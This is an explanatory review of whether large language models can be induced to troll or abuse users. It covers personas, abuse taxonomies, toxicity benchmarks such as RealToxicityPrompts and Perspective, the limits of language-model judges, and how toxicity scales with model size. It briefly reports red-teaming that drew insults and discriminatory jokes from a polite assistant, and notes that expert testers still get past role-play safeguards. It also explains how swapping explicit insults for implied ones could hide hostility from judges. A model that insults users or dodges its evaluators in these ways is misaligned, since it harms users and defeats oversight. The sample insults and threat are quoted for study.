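# Whether large language models can still be induced to troll and abuse

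## What counts as trolling and abuse from a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, "mat" gets a high probability after "The cat sat on the". Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. They produce rude answers by the same process as polite ones, and each token depends on everything already in the passage, which engineers call the context.

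### From a forum thread to an assistant

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of books, news, code and web pages, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model has to simulate the people in a web forum discussion, including their goals, writing styles and temperaments, to predict the rest of it.

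Suppose someone writes on a baking forum that their sourdough came out flat, and asks why. A regular replies, "Try reading the recipe next time, genius." The first poster answers, "Did you bake that personality yourself?" The text then ends with the regular's username. A base model given this text will write the regular's next post, most likely another jab, because threads that start like this tend to go on like this. The model is working correctly when it writes the jab, since a sudden warm apology would be a worse prediction.

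Given the same thread, a chat model would typically stay out of the quarrel. It would remark that the exchange has become unpleasant, and perhaps suggest that the starter was too cold or offer to draft a calmer reply. Two changes separate it from the base model.

The first is the layout of the text. A base model that receives only the question "What's the capital of France?" may produce similar questions about Germany and Italy, because quiz pages look like that. Researchers found they could get an answer by writing the text as a script in which a user asks the question and an assistant is about to reply. Marks and colleagues describe an early version, from 2021, that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The model was still only predicting text, but this setup made a helpful answer the likely continuation.

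The second change is alignment training, which alters the model itself. Understanding AI cites OpenAI's InstructGPT, from early 2022, as the model that showed how to do it. OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions written by people, so that it had good answers to copy. It then hired 40 contractors to rank competing answers and used the rankings to train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. A descendant of that model became the first ChatGPT.

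A chatbot's operator, the company that runs it, usually places instructions called the system prompt before the user's first message. The user usually does not see them. ChatGPT's first system prompt began, "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI." An operator can use the system prompt to ask for short answers, a formal tone, or a sarcastic one.

### The assistant is a character

"Assistant", in that first system prompt, is the name of a character that was barely specified at the start. Understanding AI asks its readers to imagine an actor hired in mid-2022 to play a "helpful, honest, harmless" AI, with a job description that didn't settle whether the voice should be robotic or sarcastic. The writer nostalgebraist wrote a long essay about this gap, *the void* (2025), and argued in the discussion beneath it that either people chose most of the notable traits of today's assistants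 early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or the models filled in what nobody had specified. Developers have since defined the character more fully. OpenAI's system prompt of January 2023 addressed the model as ChatGPT, a character with its own manner, and Anthropic later trained Claude towards a detailed description of good character.

Training a model to play the assistant more fully does not remove its ability to play other characters. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining leaves a model able to write a vast range of characters, and later training refines one of them. Some of their evidence comes from 2024 work in which researchers found an internal pattern that becomes active on text where people are being sarcastic. When the researchers amplified that pattern, the assistant's own answers became sarcastic. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal machinery to write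 the assistant as it does to write a sneering regular on a baking forum.

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same view, expresses confidence that this view explains an important part of a chatbot's behaviour, but much less confidence that it explains all of it. Longer and heavier training after pretraining might also make future models less like characters. Questions of tone, though, require only the modest claim that a chat model can still write hostile speakers, such as a novelist's villain, and that the context affects which speaker it writes.

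### Insults, threats, trolling and plain swearing

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as online abuse. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels in 18 datasets and found contradictions. One dataset used "hate speech" only for threats and incitement and labelled insults "offensive language", while three others called all of it hate speech. The paper offers a workable definition of abusive language as hurtful language that harms, insults, demeans or intimidates individuals or groups. This excludes attacks on ideas, such as "sourdough is an overrated fad".

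Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, had earlier reduced the overlapping labels to two questions: whether the text is directed at a particular person or a whole category of people, and whether the abuse is explicit or implicit. Word lists get the second question wrong by missing abuse that contains no listed words and flagging harmless text that contains them.

Swear words are not a reliable sign of abuse. A recipe that tells the cook to leave the damn dough alone for an hour contains one but insults nobody. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a paper on misleading keywords, has a category for the non-abusive use of keywords, and *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, separates undirected profanity from speech aimed at a person or group. Abuse can also consist entirely of pleasant words, as in an example that Waseem and colleagues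 reproduce from earlier research: "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" Another example is a comment praising someone's breathtaking intelligence, written in reply to a beauty-pageant contestant who had just given a poor answer.

The baking forum can supply one specimen of each kind.

| Kind | Example | What makes it so |
|---|---|---|
| Mere profanity | "Leave the damn dough alone for an hour." | A strong word with no target |
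| Explicit insult | "You killed the yeast, you idiot." | A form of words that people recognise as an insult |
| Implied insult | "Thank you so much for sharing this masterpiece", under a photograph of a flat loaf | Polite words that do not fit the occasion |
| Threat | "Post here again and I'll find out where you live." | The prospect of harm, with or without an insult |
| Trolling | "Real bakers gave up on sourdough years ago", posted to start a row | Provocation in order to get a reaction |

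Even an explicit insult has to be judged in context. Jonathan Culpeper, a linguist who has studied rudeness for three decades, warns in Lancaster University's *Strategies* against counting rude expressions on the assumption that each one is actually rude. Friends call each other names as banter, which brings them closer. A user who has spent an hour trading mock insults with a chatbot may be in the same position.

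Implied insults are harder to identify. Culpeper calls them implicational impoliteness, because the offence comes from the words together with their context, or from the context alone, rather than from a conventional rude formula. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) summarises the three triggers that Culpeper found in his data.

An utterance is informationally marked when it breaks an ordinary expectation about exchanging information, such as the expectation that people say only what they have grounds for. One example is the talent-show judge Simon Cowell telling a contestant, "I can honestly say that you're the worst singer in the world." Cowell has not heard every singer in the world, so the listener looks for another meaning and easily finds one.

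A polite formula can also clash with the rest of its sentence, as in "thank you … for ruining my day", or with the situation, as when someone says "thank you so very much" to the person who has just damaged their car. The two linguists suggest that most British sarcasm works this way.

The last trigger is a contextual mismatch, where words that are neither rude nor polite in themselves do not suit the speaker or the moment. A parent can ordinarily tell a child to "be quiet", but the same words are an affront when a child says them to a parent. Silence can also be rude when the situation calls for thanks.

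The share of rudeness that uses explicit conventional forms varies with the source of the data. Tantucci and Culpeper cite one study of face-to-face disputes in hate-crime cases, where 89.3% of the impolite utterances used such forms, and another of YouTube comments about Barack Obama's election, where 93.5% did. But when Culpeper (2011) collected 100 reports of events that people had experienced as impolite, 59 involved no conventional formula. These figures are compatible, because people in the middle of an argument use the first insult that comes to mind, whereas someone reporting an incident may well choose something subtler that hurt. A detector built around rude formulae could therefore work well on heated arguments but miss more than half of the incidents that Culpeper's informants reported.

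An implied insult is not always milder than an explicit one. In a small study by Culpeper, participants rated departures from conventional forms as more impolite, other things being equal, although he considers the evidence on directness and offence mixed. This matters particularly for chat models, because an assistant that has learnt to avoid swear words can still be scathing. Tantucci and Culpeper found that ChatGPT used sarcasm more often than the people whose quarrels it was continuing.

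Trolling differs from all of these because its definition depends on purpose. In *Researching online abuse*, Hardaker (2013) examined how people used the word in an 80-million-word collection of online discussion. She defines trolling as the deliberate use of aggression, deception or manipulation online to start or worsen a conflict, typically for amusement. The methods range from mild provocation, such as recommending Darwin to a Christian group, through sneering at a typing error, to threats of murder. Some trolling contains no abusive language.

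A sensible test for trolling by a language model is the text and its likely effect, so output counts if a reader would understand it as provoking or mocking someone to get a reaction. Tests that depend on the troll's amusement or success are harder to apply. Nobody has shown that a language model is amused by anything, and *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication*, an earlier paper by Hardaker, lists success as a condition of trolling, alongside aggression, deception and disruption. Success presumably requires someone to take the bait, so a strict reading would exclude almost every laboratory test, where no one is on the other end. The 2013 definition allows a broader reading because it includes "perceived" in brackets after "deliberate", so what the reader reasonably takes to be baiting counts. Threats can be judged the same way, since a person can still receive a threat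 from a chatbot that usually cannot carry it out.

### Who asked for it?

The same insulting sentence can mean very different things about a model, depending on what came before it.

In requested abuse, the user asks for the abusive text and the model follows the instruction. For example, a writer might ask for a hostile forum regular's next three posts for a comic novel, or someone might ask the chatbot to mock bread they baked. The hostility begins with the user, but the request may still be a bad one, for instance if the target is a real classmate.

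Abuse can be induced by context as well as by request. In these cases the user has not asked for an insult, but something in the preceding text makes one a likely continuation. The operator's system prompt may have assigned a rude persona, or the user may have pasted in a hostile thread or sworn at the chatbot for twenty messages.

Abuse is unprompted when a chatbot insults someone in reply to an ordinary, civil message, with no rude persona or quarrel anywhere in the context. For example, someone asks why their loaf is flat and the chatbot calls them an idiot.

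Some cases are hard to classify. Tantucci and Culpeper gave ChatGPT transcripts of real arguments over parking spaces and asked for the "most plausible response" by one speaker to another. They didn't specify a tone, so the hostility came from the transcript, and the case counts as abuse prompted by context rather than by request. But the insults were addressed to the other speaker in the dialogue, not to the user. The same insult would be worse as a reply to a user's bad-tempered complaint.

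Marks and colleagues explain what training teaches a model by comparing it to praising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. The same distinction applies to interpreting a model's output. A convincing villain written on request is evidence of skill at writing villains, while an insult to a civil stranger is evidence about the assistant itself.

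Showing that a model can be induced to troll or abuse takes different evidence from showing that it does so in practice. One abusive reply that other people can reproduce is enough to show that it can be induced, but failing to get one shows little, because the result depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried. Understanding AI reports that developers have mostly stopped casual users from getting past the safeguards with role-play, but that expert testers still regularly succeed.

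The second question is about a rate, so the answer depends on which conversations are counted. If testers draw insults from a model with 30 out of 100 prompts that they designed for the purpose, the 30% applies to those prompts and is almost no evidence of how often the model insults people in ordinary use. Sharan Maiya, a researcher who works on training models' characters, made a related complaint to Understanding AI about laboratory tests of AI misconduct in general. Maiya said that if the set-up is a story that plainly builds towards the AI doing something bad, it is "not very surprising" when the AI does it. A screenshot of a vicious reply may come from real use, but it often omits the earlier messages, and nobody knows how many harmless conversations were never captured.

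Testing for unprompted abuse requires a large number of ordinary conversations. If 10,000 randomly chosen civil messages produce no abusive reply, a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts the upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million such messages a day would produce about 300 abusive replies daily.

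## How is abusive tone measured, and what do the measures miss?

Measuring how often a model is abusive requires judging whether each reply in a sample is abusive. Few research groups can pay people to read tens of thousands of replies, so most have used software instead. For several years, researchers usually had the model continue a fixed set of sentence openings and scored the results with one automatic classifier.

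### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* from sentences on English web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. They scored the sentences with the Perspective API, a free online service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They then picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each one in half, and used the first halves, about 12 tokens long on average, as prompts. Toxic sentences are fairly rare, so they sampled evenly across the scale to get far more hostile text than the web normally contains. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more on their own, and the other 77,000 score less.

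The model under test generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, with some randomness so that they differ. Perspective scores every continuation, and those scoring 0.5 or more count as toxic.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all the prompts. If 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.8, the prompt contributes 0.8, although its mean score is 0.13. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher.

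Both figures describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the rate for a single continuation. If each continuation has the same independent probability *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^25. If *p* is 2%, that is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. A developer could report that 98% of the model's continuations are non-toxic, and a critic could report that about 40% of prompts produced a toxic one, and both would be correct. With 100 attempts per prompt, the 40% would rise to 87%.

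The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce toxic text. Suppose instead that all the toxic text comes from one prompt in ten, and that a fifth of the continuations of those prompts are toxic. The average is still 2%, but only about 10% of prompts produce a toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Neither figure determines the other, so a careful report gives both.

Real data from GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, show the effect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation for each prompt in a subset of the same collection, whereas the 2020 experiment generated 25 per prompt.

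| Test of GPT-2 | Toxic output |
|---|---|
| One continuation per prompt (Surana and colleagues) | 4.2% of continuations |
| 25 texts written with no prompt (Gehman and colleagues) | At least one in 33% of sets |
| 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt (Gehman and colleagues) | At least one for 48% of prompts |
| 25 continuations of a toxic prompt (Gehman and colleagues) | At least one for 88% of prompts |

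If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation, well above the 48% for non-toxic prompts. The gap probably comes partly from differences in risk between prompts and partly from changes to Perspective between the two studies.

The test also provides little evidence of whether a model will insult a user. The model has to finish a sentence, which is a natural task for a base model but not what people ask of a chat model. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from each of the five untreated models they tested. Many of those prompts were already toxic. The innocuous ones tended to end in an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of", so the model continued with somebody's speech or a stock vulgarity, addressed to no one in particular. The toxic prompts therefore measure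 abuse that the context brings out. The non-toxic ones come closer to testing unprompted abuse, but they still don't test whether a model would insult someone who asked a civil question.

### What a Perspective score means

In 2020 Perspective was a neural network trained on reader comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from producing any word on a long list of slurs and swear words, the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%, so the classifier was clearly reacting to more than those words. Three of the researchers also judged texts by hand. They agreed with Perspective's scores on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was therefore less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the test uses it to grade.

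Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition is useful to a newspaper that wants a pleasant comment section, but it fits trolling poorly because trolls want people to stay and argue. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, cites evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. The review also found that the definition requires both rudeness and the likely effect of making people leave, while the labelling instructions for the training data let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either.

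Researchers also disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had adjusted the scores for that purpose. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made the adjustment on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. The objection matters when toxic text is rare. If nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 are toxic in a half-toxic collection, then a toxic text is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. But if only 20 of 1,000 replies are toxic, harmless replies outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1, so only about 16% of the replies with a score of 0.9 would be toxic. This calculation assumes that the replies otherwise resemble the collection, which is doubtful for chatbot text, but it shows why a score of 0.9 in ordinary use is weaker evidence than it looks.

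### Insults it misses and harmless text it flags

Perspective scores a short text without any information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before, and it reads only the first 501 characters. "Thank you so much for sharing this masterpiece" gets the same score under a photo of a good loaf of bread as under a photo of a flat one. More training could not teach a classifier of this design to distinguish the compliment from the insult, because the two are worded identically.

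Coded hatred is also hard to detect, because understanding it requires background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech and detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 score against human judgements of incivility was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flagged, and it reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The score for an insult also depends on its language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

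Jigsaw's classifier also flags harmless comments as toxic, and this error falls mostly on people who are themselves frequent targets of abuse. Jigsaw's early tests found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. Later studies in the review found that the classifier also over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argue against hatred, which often have to quote or name what they oppose. This is probably because the classifier relies on surface features such as dialect markers and identity terms. Outsiders cannot trace the cause further because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the comments or which dialects they spoke. Academic classifiers show the same dialect bias.

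False positives and false negatives do not cancel out in a test of a chatbot. The test may rate a model as hostile for writing affectionate banter in a dialect, and it may miss the hostility in another model's icy congratulations to a struggling baker.

The same text can get different toxicity scores at different times because Jigsaw retrained its classifier, without announcing every change. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in 2023 and found that about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic while 232 had moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. The order of the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking also changed, although the models' outputs had not. Unless a model and its predecessor are scored with the same version of the classifier, the newer model may appear less toxic because the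 classifier changed.

### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February. Jigsaw offers no help with migration and names no successor, mentioning only "various tools available that were inspired by Perspective's capabilities".

Hartmann and colleagues examined the main candidates and found none with both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so a harmless recipe containing the word "damn" would be scored as toxic. OpenAI's moderation service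 is free and sorts text into 13 categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw could. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that label text according to a written policy, so researchers can supply their own definition of abuse. However, the results depend on the wording of that policy, which researchers rarely track carefully.

To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive will help researchers interpret old results, but they cannot use it to score text from new models.

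### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use a general language model, known as a judge, in place of a classifier. They give it the reply, as much of the conversation as they like and a definition of what to look for, and it returns a label or a score. Because the judge can read the whole exchange, it could in principle use context that is missing from the reply itself, such as the fact that the loaf was flat.

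Judges detect plain rudeness well but are much worse at detecting indirect criticism. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents playing games of hidden roles, compared its judge with human labels on two sets of remarks. The judge matched the human labels on 91% of 43 remarks that both researchers had labelled the same way, and on 70% of 135 pieces of feedback about things like recitals and presentations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 for the first set and 0.59 for the second. In the feedback, the judge caught all 31 blunt criticisms but only 1 of the 14 indirect ones.

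The judge failed because it saw only the remarks, while the people who labelled the feedback also knew what each speaker privately thought. When someone who had rated a performance 0 out of 3 said "It was interesting", they marked it as veiled criticism. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise rate, and a human reader without the private ratings might have missed many of them too. Still, the failure would badly distort a test of chatbots. Suppose a model gives 20 explicit insults and 20 implied ones in 1,000 replies, and the judge catches every explicit insult but only one implied insult in 14. It would count about 21 insults instead of 40. If the developer then trained the model to replace every explicit insult with an implied one, the judge would count about 3, and the model would appear to have almost stopped insulting people. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* gives a reason to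 take this seriously, since ChatGPT often implied insults there instead of stating them outright.

Linguists have begun to test directly whether language models can recognize impoliteness. Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre, whose work features in Uppsala University's *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?*, published an exploratory study in 2025 of ChatGPT's pragmatic awareness, its grasp of what people mean beyond the literal words. The most detailed recent figures come from *The Mask of Civility* (2026), in which Zhang, Xiang and Liu asked six models to sort 100 Chinese exchanges into politeness, impoliteness and mock politeness. Without examples or definitions, the models got between 72% and 86% right, and GPT-5.1 got 81%. A closer look at one model's errors showed that Kimi reliably spotted open rudeness but tended to mistake mock politeness for sincere politeness.

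Giving GPT-5.1 one example per category lowered its score to 70%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the style of the examples did not fit the material. The choice of examples may also have contributed, because one of them, a sarcastic remark from a television drama, was labelled as impoliteness rather than mock politeness. A model could hardly be expected to infer that distinction, even if specialists make it.

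*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same drama, *Empresses in the Palace*, for a larger and harder test. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival on conceiving within a few days. The words are kind, but everyone in the hall knows that the Emperor has scarcely visited the rival, so the remark hints that he may not be the father. The Empress understands this, while a less perceptive consort takes the remark as praise. The researchers drew 1,592 questions from 47 hours of expert commentary on such lines and used 791 of them to compare 34 models.

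GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two strongest models overall, correctly labelled 89.6% of the lines as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude. GPT-5, from 2025, correctly labelled 59.4%. But when the models had to describe how each listener in the scene would react, Astra scored highest with only 58.4%. Predicting reactions is closer to what a test of trolling requires, because trolling depends on how someone is likely to take a remark.

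Scores on dialogue from a famous drama may overstate the models' ability, since they have presumably seen discussion of it in training. When the researchers changed the characters' names but not the dialogue, the accuracy of one strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. There is also no simple way to improve a judge by instruction. Zhang and colleagues generally got better results when they explained mock politeness to the models, but when Kang and colleagues gave three models a textbook definition, all three did worse, by 5 to 16 percentage points. An expert's explanation of the particular line raised one model's score from 65.7% to 85.2%, but a researcher who already had such an explanation for every reply would not need a model to judge them.

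Agreement between judges does not rule out a blind spot they all share. Kang and colleagues had different models grade the descriptions of listeners' reactions and got almost identical rankings, which suggests only that the choice of judge made little difference in their experiment.

A measure that misses implicit hatred can spoil an experiment. ToxiGen contains 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Some are harmless, but many demean the group without using slurs, for instance by presenting a stereotype as a fact about poverty. Surana and colleagues took openings from it and had a version of GPT-2 with a filter against toxic language continue them. Perspective scored only 1.5% of the results as toxic. They treat this as a weakness of the filter, since it had let nothing through on ordinary prompts. The true figure could be much higher, because many of the openings invite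 the sort of text that Perspective tends to miss. Replacing Perspective with a language model would not necessarily solve the problem. The same paper cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often misread hatred expressed through metaphor, and Llama Guard and ShieldGemma often labelled it harmless.

### What a measure of trolling would need

To test usefully for trolling, whoever scores a reply needs the messages before it and any system prompt. These show whether the user asked for mockery, whether friendly insults came first, and whether a criticism was accurate, such as a remark that the loaf in a photograph hadn't risen. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to use this information, and to report when it is missing instead of scoring the text alone.

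The record should also include the target, since a model can use the same words to jeer at the user and to write a villain jeering at the hero of a novel.

The standard for judging tone has to come from more than one person. *Research examines how to help AI tools better detect sarcasm* (Toronto Metropolitan University, 2026) points out that people, too, find sarcasm hard to detect without a voice or a face to go by. If six readers in ten would feel mocked by a reply, the test should record that proportion rather than simply label the reply "abusive". Hartmann and colleagues propose scores like this that reflect how far people agree, along with a record of which groups disagreed. For trolling, raters should judge provocation separately from rudeness.

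A model judge can then extend the human ratings to a much larger sample. Researchers should first measure its accuracy separately on explicit and implied insults, since a single average would have hidden the 1 in 14 figure. They should also publish the judge's instructions and exact version, and report the rate for single replies alongside any figure for the worst of 25.

These methods cost more than sending sentences to a free service, and they also raise privacy problems. A test that uses context needs whole conversations, and the most informative are real people's conversations with a chatbot, which they did not expect a stranger to read.

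## Are larger and more capable models less prone to it?

Size alone has not made language models more civil. In experiments between 2021 and 2024, large base models usually wrote more toxic text than small ones from the same family when both continued passages from the web. But when researchers put examples of polite conversation before hostile passages, the large models improved more than the small ones.

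Size means the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A fair test of size compares models that one developer trained on the same text. GPT-2 and a current chatbot differ in size, but also in training data and alignment training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

### Size comparisons from 2021 to 2024

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested six DeepMind base models, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion in the largest, Gopher. DeepMind trained all six on the same dataset for the same number of tokens. The models continued a tenth of the sentence openings in the RealToxicityPrompts test, and Perspective scored the toxicity. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, especially in the larger models. The effect of size levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters, although that figure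 is approximate because the family had no model between 7.1 and 280 billion.

Without a prompt, the DeepMind models wrote little toxic text, and larger models did not write more of it. Their output was slightly less toxic than the training data. It was mostly text resembling web pages and articles, not replies to users.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test on Anthropic's models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The test used 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings from the same collection, and an open-source classifier instead of Perspective. Average toxicity rose steadily with model size after both toxic and non-toxic openings.

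They also ran the test with sample conversations before each opening, using the fourteen that Marks and colleagues describe. The assistant in those conversations is always polite but never has to refuse a harmful request. The conversations reduced toxicity after both kinds of opening. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became much larger at about 12 billion parameters. Training the models to write as if the conversations were present, without including them, worked about as well.

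Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) also reported, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, that toxicity rose smoothly with model size. They suggested that the trend might be general, because DeepMind had found something similar. However, their models appear to be the ones Askell and colleagues had tested, so the two Anthropic papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

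Two years later, a broader study found almost no correlation between size and toxicity in base models. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 models on web text in 17 languages. Its prompts averaged about 400 tokens, far longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts, so the models had much more context to match. Across all the base models, the correlation was only 0.015, which means that size would account for about 0.02% of the variation in toxicity on a straight-line fit.

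The relationship was clearer within a single family, Pythia, a set of base models of different sizes trained on the same data. On English prompts, the Pythia models with more than a billion parameters were at least 0.3 standard deviations more toxic than the smallest, which has 70 million. The increase levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. Differences between families, such as the training text their developers chose, probably hide the effect of size when all the models are pooled.

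Toxicity did not change consistently with size in chat models. It fell and then rose as Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chat model from 2023, grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it rose and then fell in Tulu 2-DPO, another family with alignment training. The 70-billion-parameter models differed from their smaller versions by less than 0.15 standard deviations, a very small gap. The 13-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2-Chat had the two lowest average scores of all 62 models, at 0.078 and 0.088 on Perspective's scale.

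Jain and colleagues consider the question unresolved for chat models. They suggest that developers may tune the smaller versions less carefully, or that harmful behaviour may be harder to train out of a small model.

A low toxicity score can also be a sign of poor output. In the languages with the least available text, the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual instruction-following models, had an average toxicity of 0.163, compared with 0.222 for the 7.1-billion version. But the small model's answers averaged only 96 characters, while those of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 524. Jain and colleagues suspect that the small model scored low because its output was short and poor.

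### Why size can push toxicity up or down

Models that are better at predicting text fit their output more closely to the context. They can therefore be more abusive than weaker models in one test and less abusive in another, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 1% of web discussions are hostile, and insults make up 70% of posts in hostile discussions and 2% in civil ones. Insults then make up about 2.7% of all posts. A weak model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of discussion can at best predict an insult 2.7% of the time in both, while a strong model predicts one 70% of the time in hostile discussions and 2% in civil ones.

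On ordinary web text, both models would write insults 2.7% of the time. But if a researcher tested them on a set of prompts in which half were hostile, the strong model's rate would be 36% and the weak model's would still be 2.7%. The researcher would conclude that the strong model was much more abusive, when it was only better at recognising hostile prompts.

The DeepMind results fit this account. As the models grew, toxicity without a prompt stayed flat, while toxicity after hostile prompts increased. The account could also explain the levelling off, since a model that already recognises a hostile passage and continues it convincingly gains little from more parameters. On the baking forum, a small model might follow the quarrel over the flat sourdough with a recipe, while a larger one would write the regular's next jab.

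Rae and colleagues wrote a prompt that introduced the model as a respectful, polite and inclusive conversation partner, followed by questions adapted from RealToxicityPrompts. With this prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size. Above 117 million parameters, it tended to fall slightly as models grew, except in response to the most toxic questions. The researchers suggest that larger models may take better account of the instructions.

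Askell and colleagues found further support for this explanation in a programming test. Adding the fourteen polite conversations to the prompt made their small models worse at programming, presumably by confusing them, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better with them. If a small model cannot make sense of a long prompt, it cannot follow a request for civility in it either. By the same reasoning, a larger model should also be better at following a request for rudeness.

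Some of the evidence fits this account less neatly. In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts to a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. They compared its continuations with the original human endings, though they did not compare models of different sizes. The toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the openings, whereas the human endings became slightly less toxic as the openings became more toxic. A model that predicted these endings perfectly would also have become slightly less toxic.

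Part of this discrepancy arises because Gehman and colleagues chose whole sentences by toxicity before cutting them, so many sentences with a clean first half were included because their second half was toxic. Those human endings are therefore a poor guide to how people usually continue a clean opening. But Du and colleagues also point out that large models are sometimes influenced too strongly by their prompts and repeat phrases from them, so some of their apparent skill at matching a hostile writer may be copying.

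The way the sentences were chosen could also help explain why toxicity rose with size in Anthropic's models even after non-toxic openings. An opening that breaks off at "full of" hints at a vulgar ending, which a better model may be more likely to supply. Jain and colleagues explain the similar rise in Pythia differently, saying that toxic text is rare in the training data and only models above a certain size learn to reproduce it. Both explanations could be true, and neither study tested them against each other.

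### What a model can write and what it tends to write

A capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, such as writing a convincing insult when the context calls for one. A disposition is what it tends to do across a range of situations, such as a week of ordinary customer questions. The size comparisons are good evidence about capability, but what they show about disposition applies mainly to models continuing web text.

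Larger models are better at recognising abuse. Rae and colleagues showed the DeepMind models a few labelled reader comments and asked them to classify another. The smaller models did no better than chance. With 20 examples, Gopher rated a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one about 76% of the time. Classifiers built for the purpose did much better.

Gopher also identified figures of speech far more accurately than smaller models in the same family, with 52.7% correct against 16.8% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model. This was the largest gain from size among the study's 152 tasks. The skill is relevant to implied insults such as sarcastic compliments.

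Knowing more about abuse does not determine how a model behaves, because it can use the same knowledge to detect an insult, avoid one or write one. Gopher classified toxic comments when Rae and colleagues gave it labelled examples, and acted as a mostly polite assistant when they gave it the polite prompt. They also describe work in which Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write questions designed to make the polite version misbehave. The polite version insulted the user and repeated discriminatory jokes, among other things.

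Developers often have good reasons to keep this knowledge in a model. A translation system, for example, should translate an insult in a novel as an insult, and a moderation tool has to detect insults. Rae and colleagues therefore distinguish between using a model to classify text, where knowledge of abuse is useful, and using it to write text, where the developer may want no abuse at all.

Even a direct request can leave a model's capability unclear. When Ganguli and colleagues asked a 52-billion-parameter assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offensive things that other AI systems had supposedly done, getting some details wrong. The exchange does not show whether the model was unable to write an insult or interpreted the request differently.

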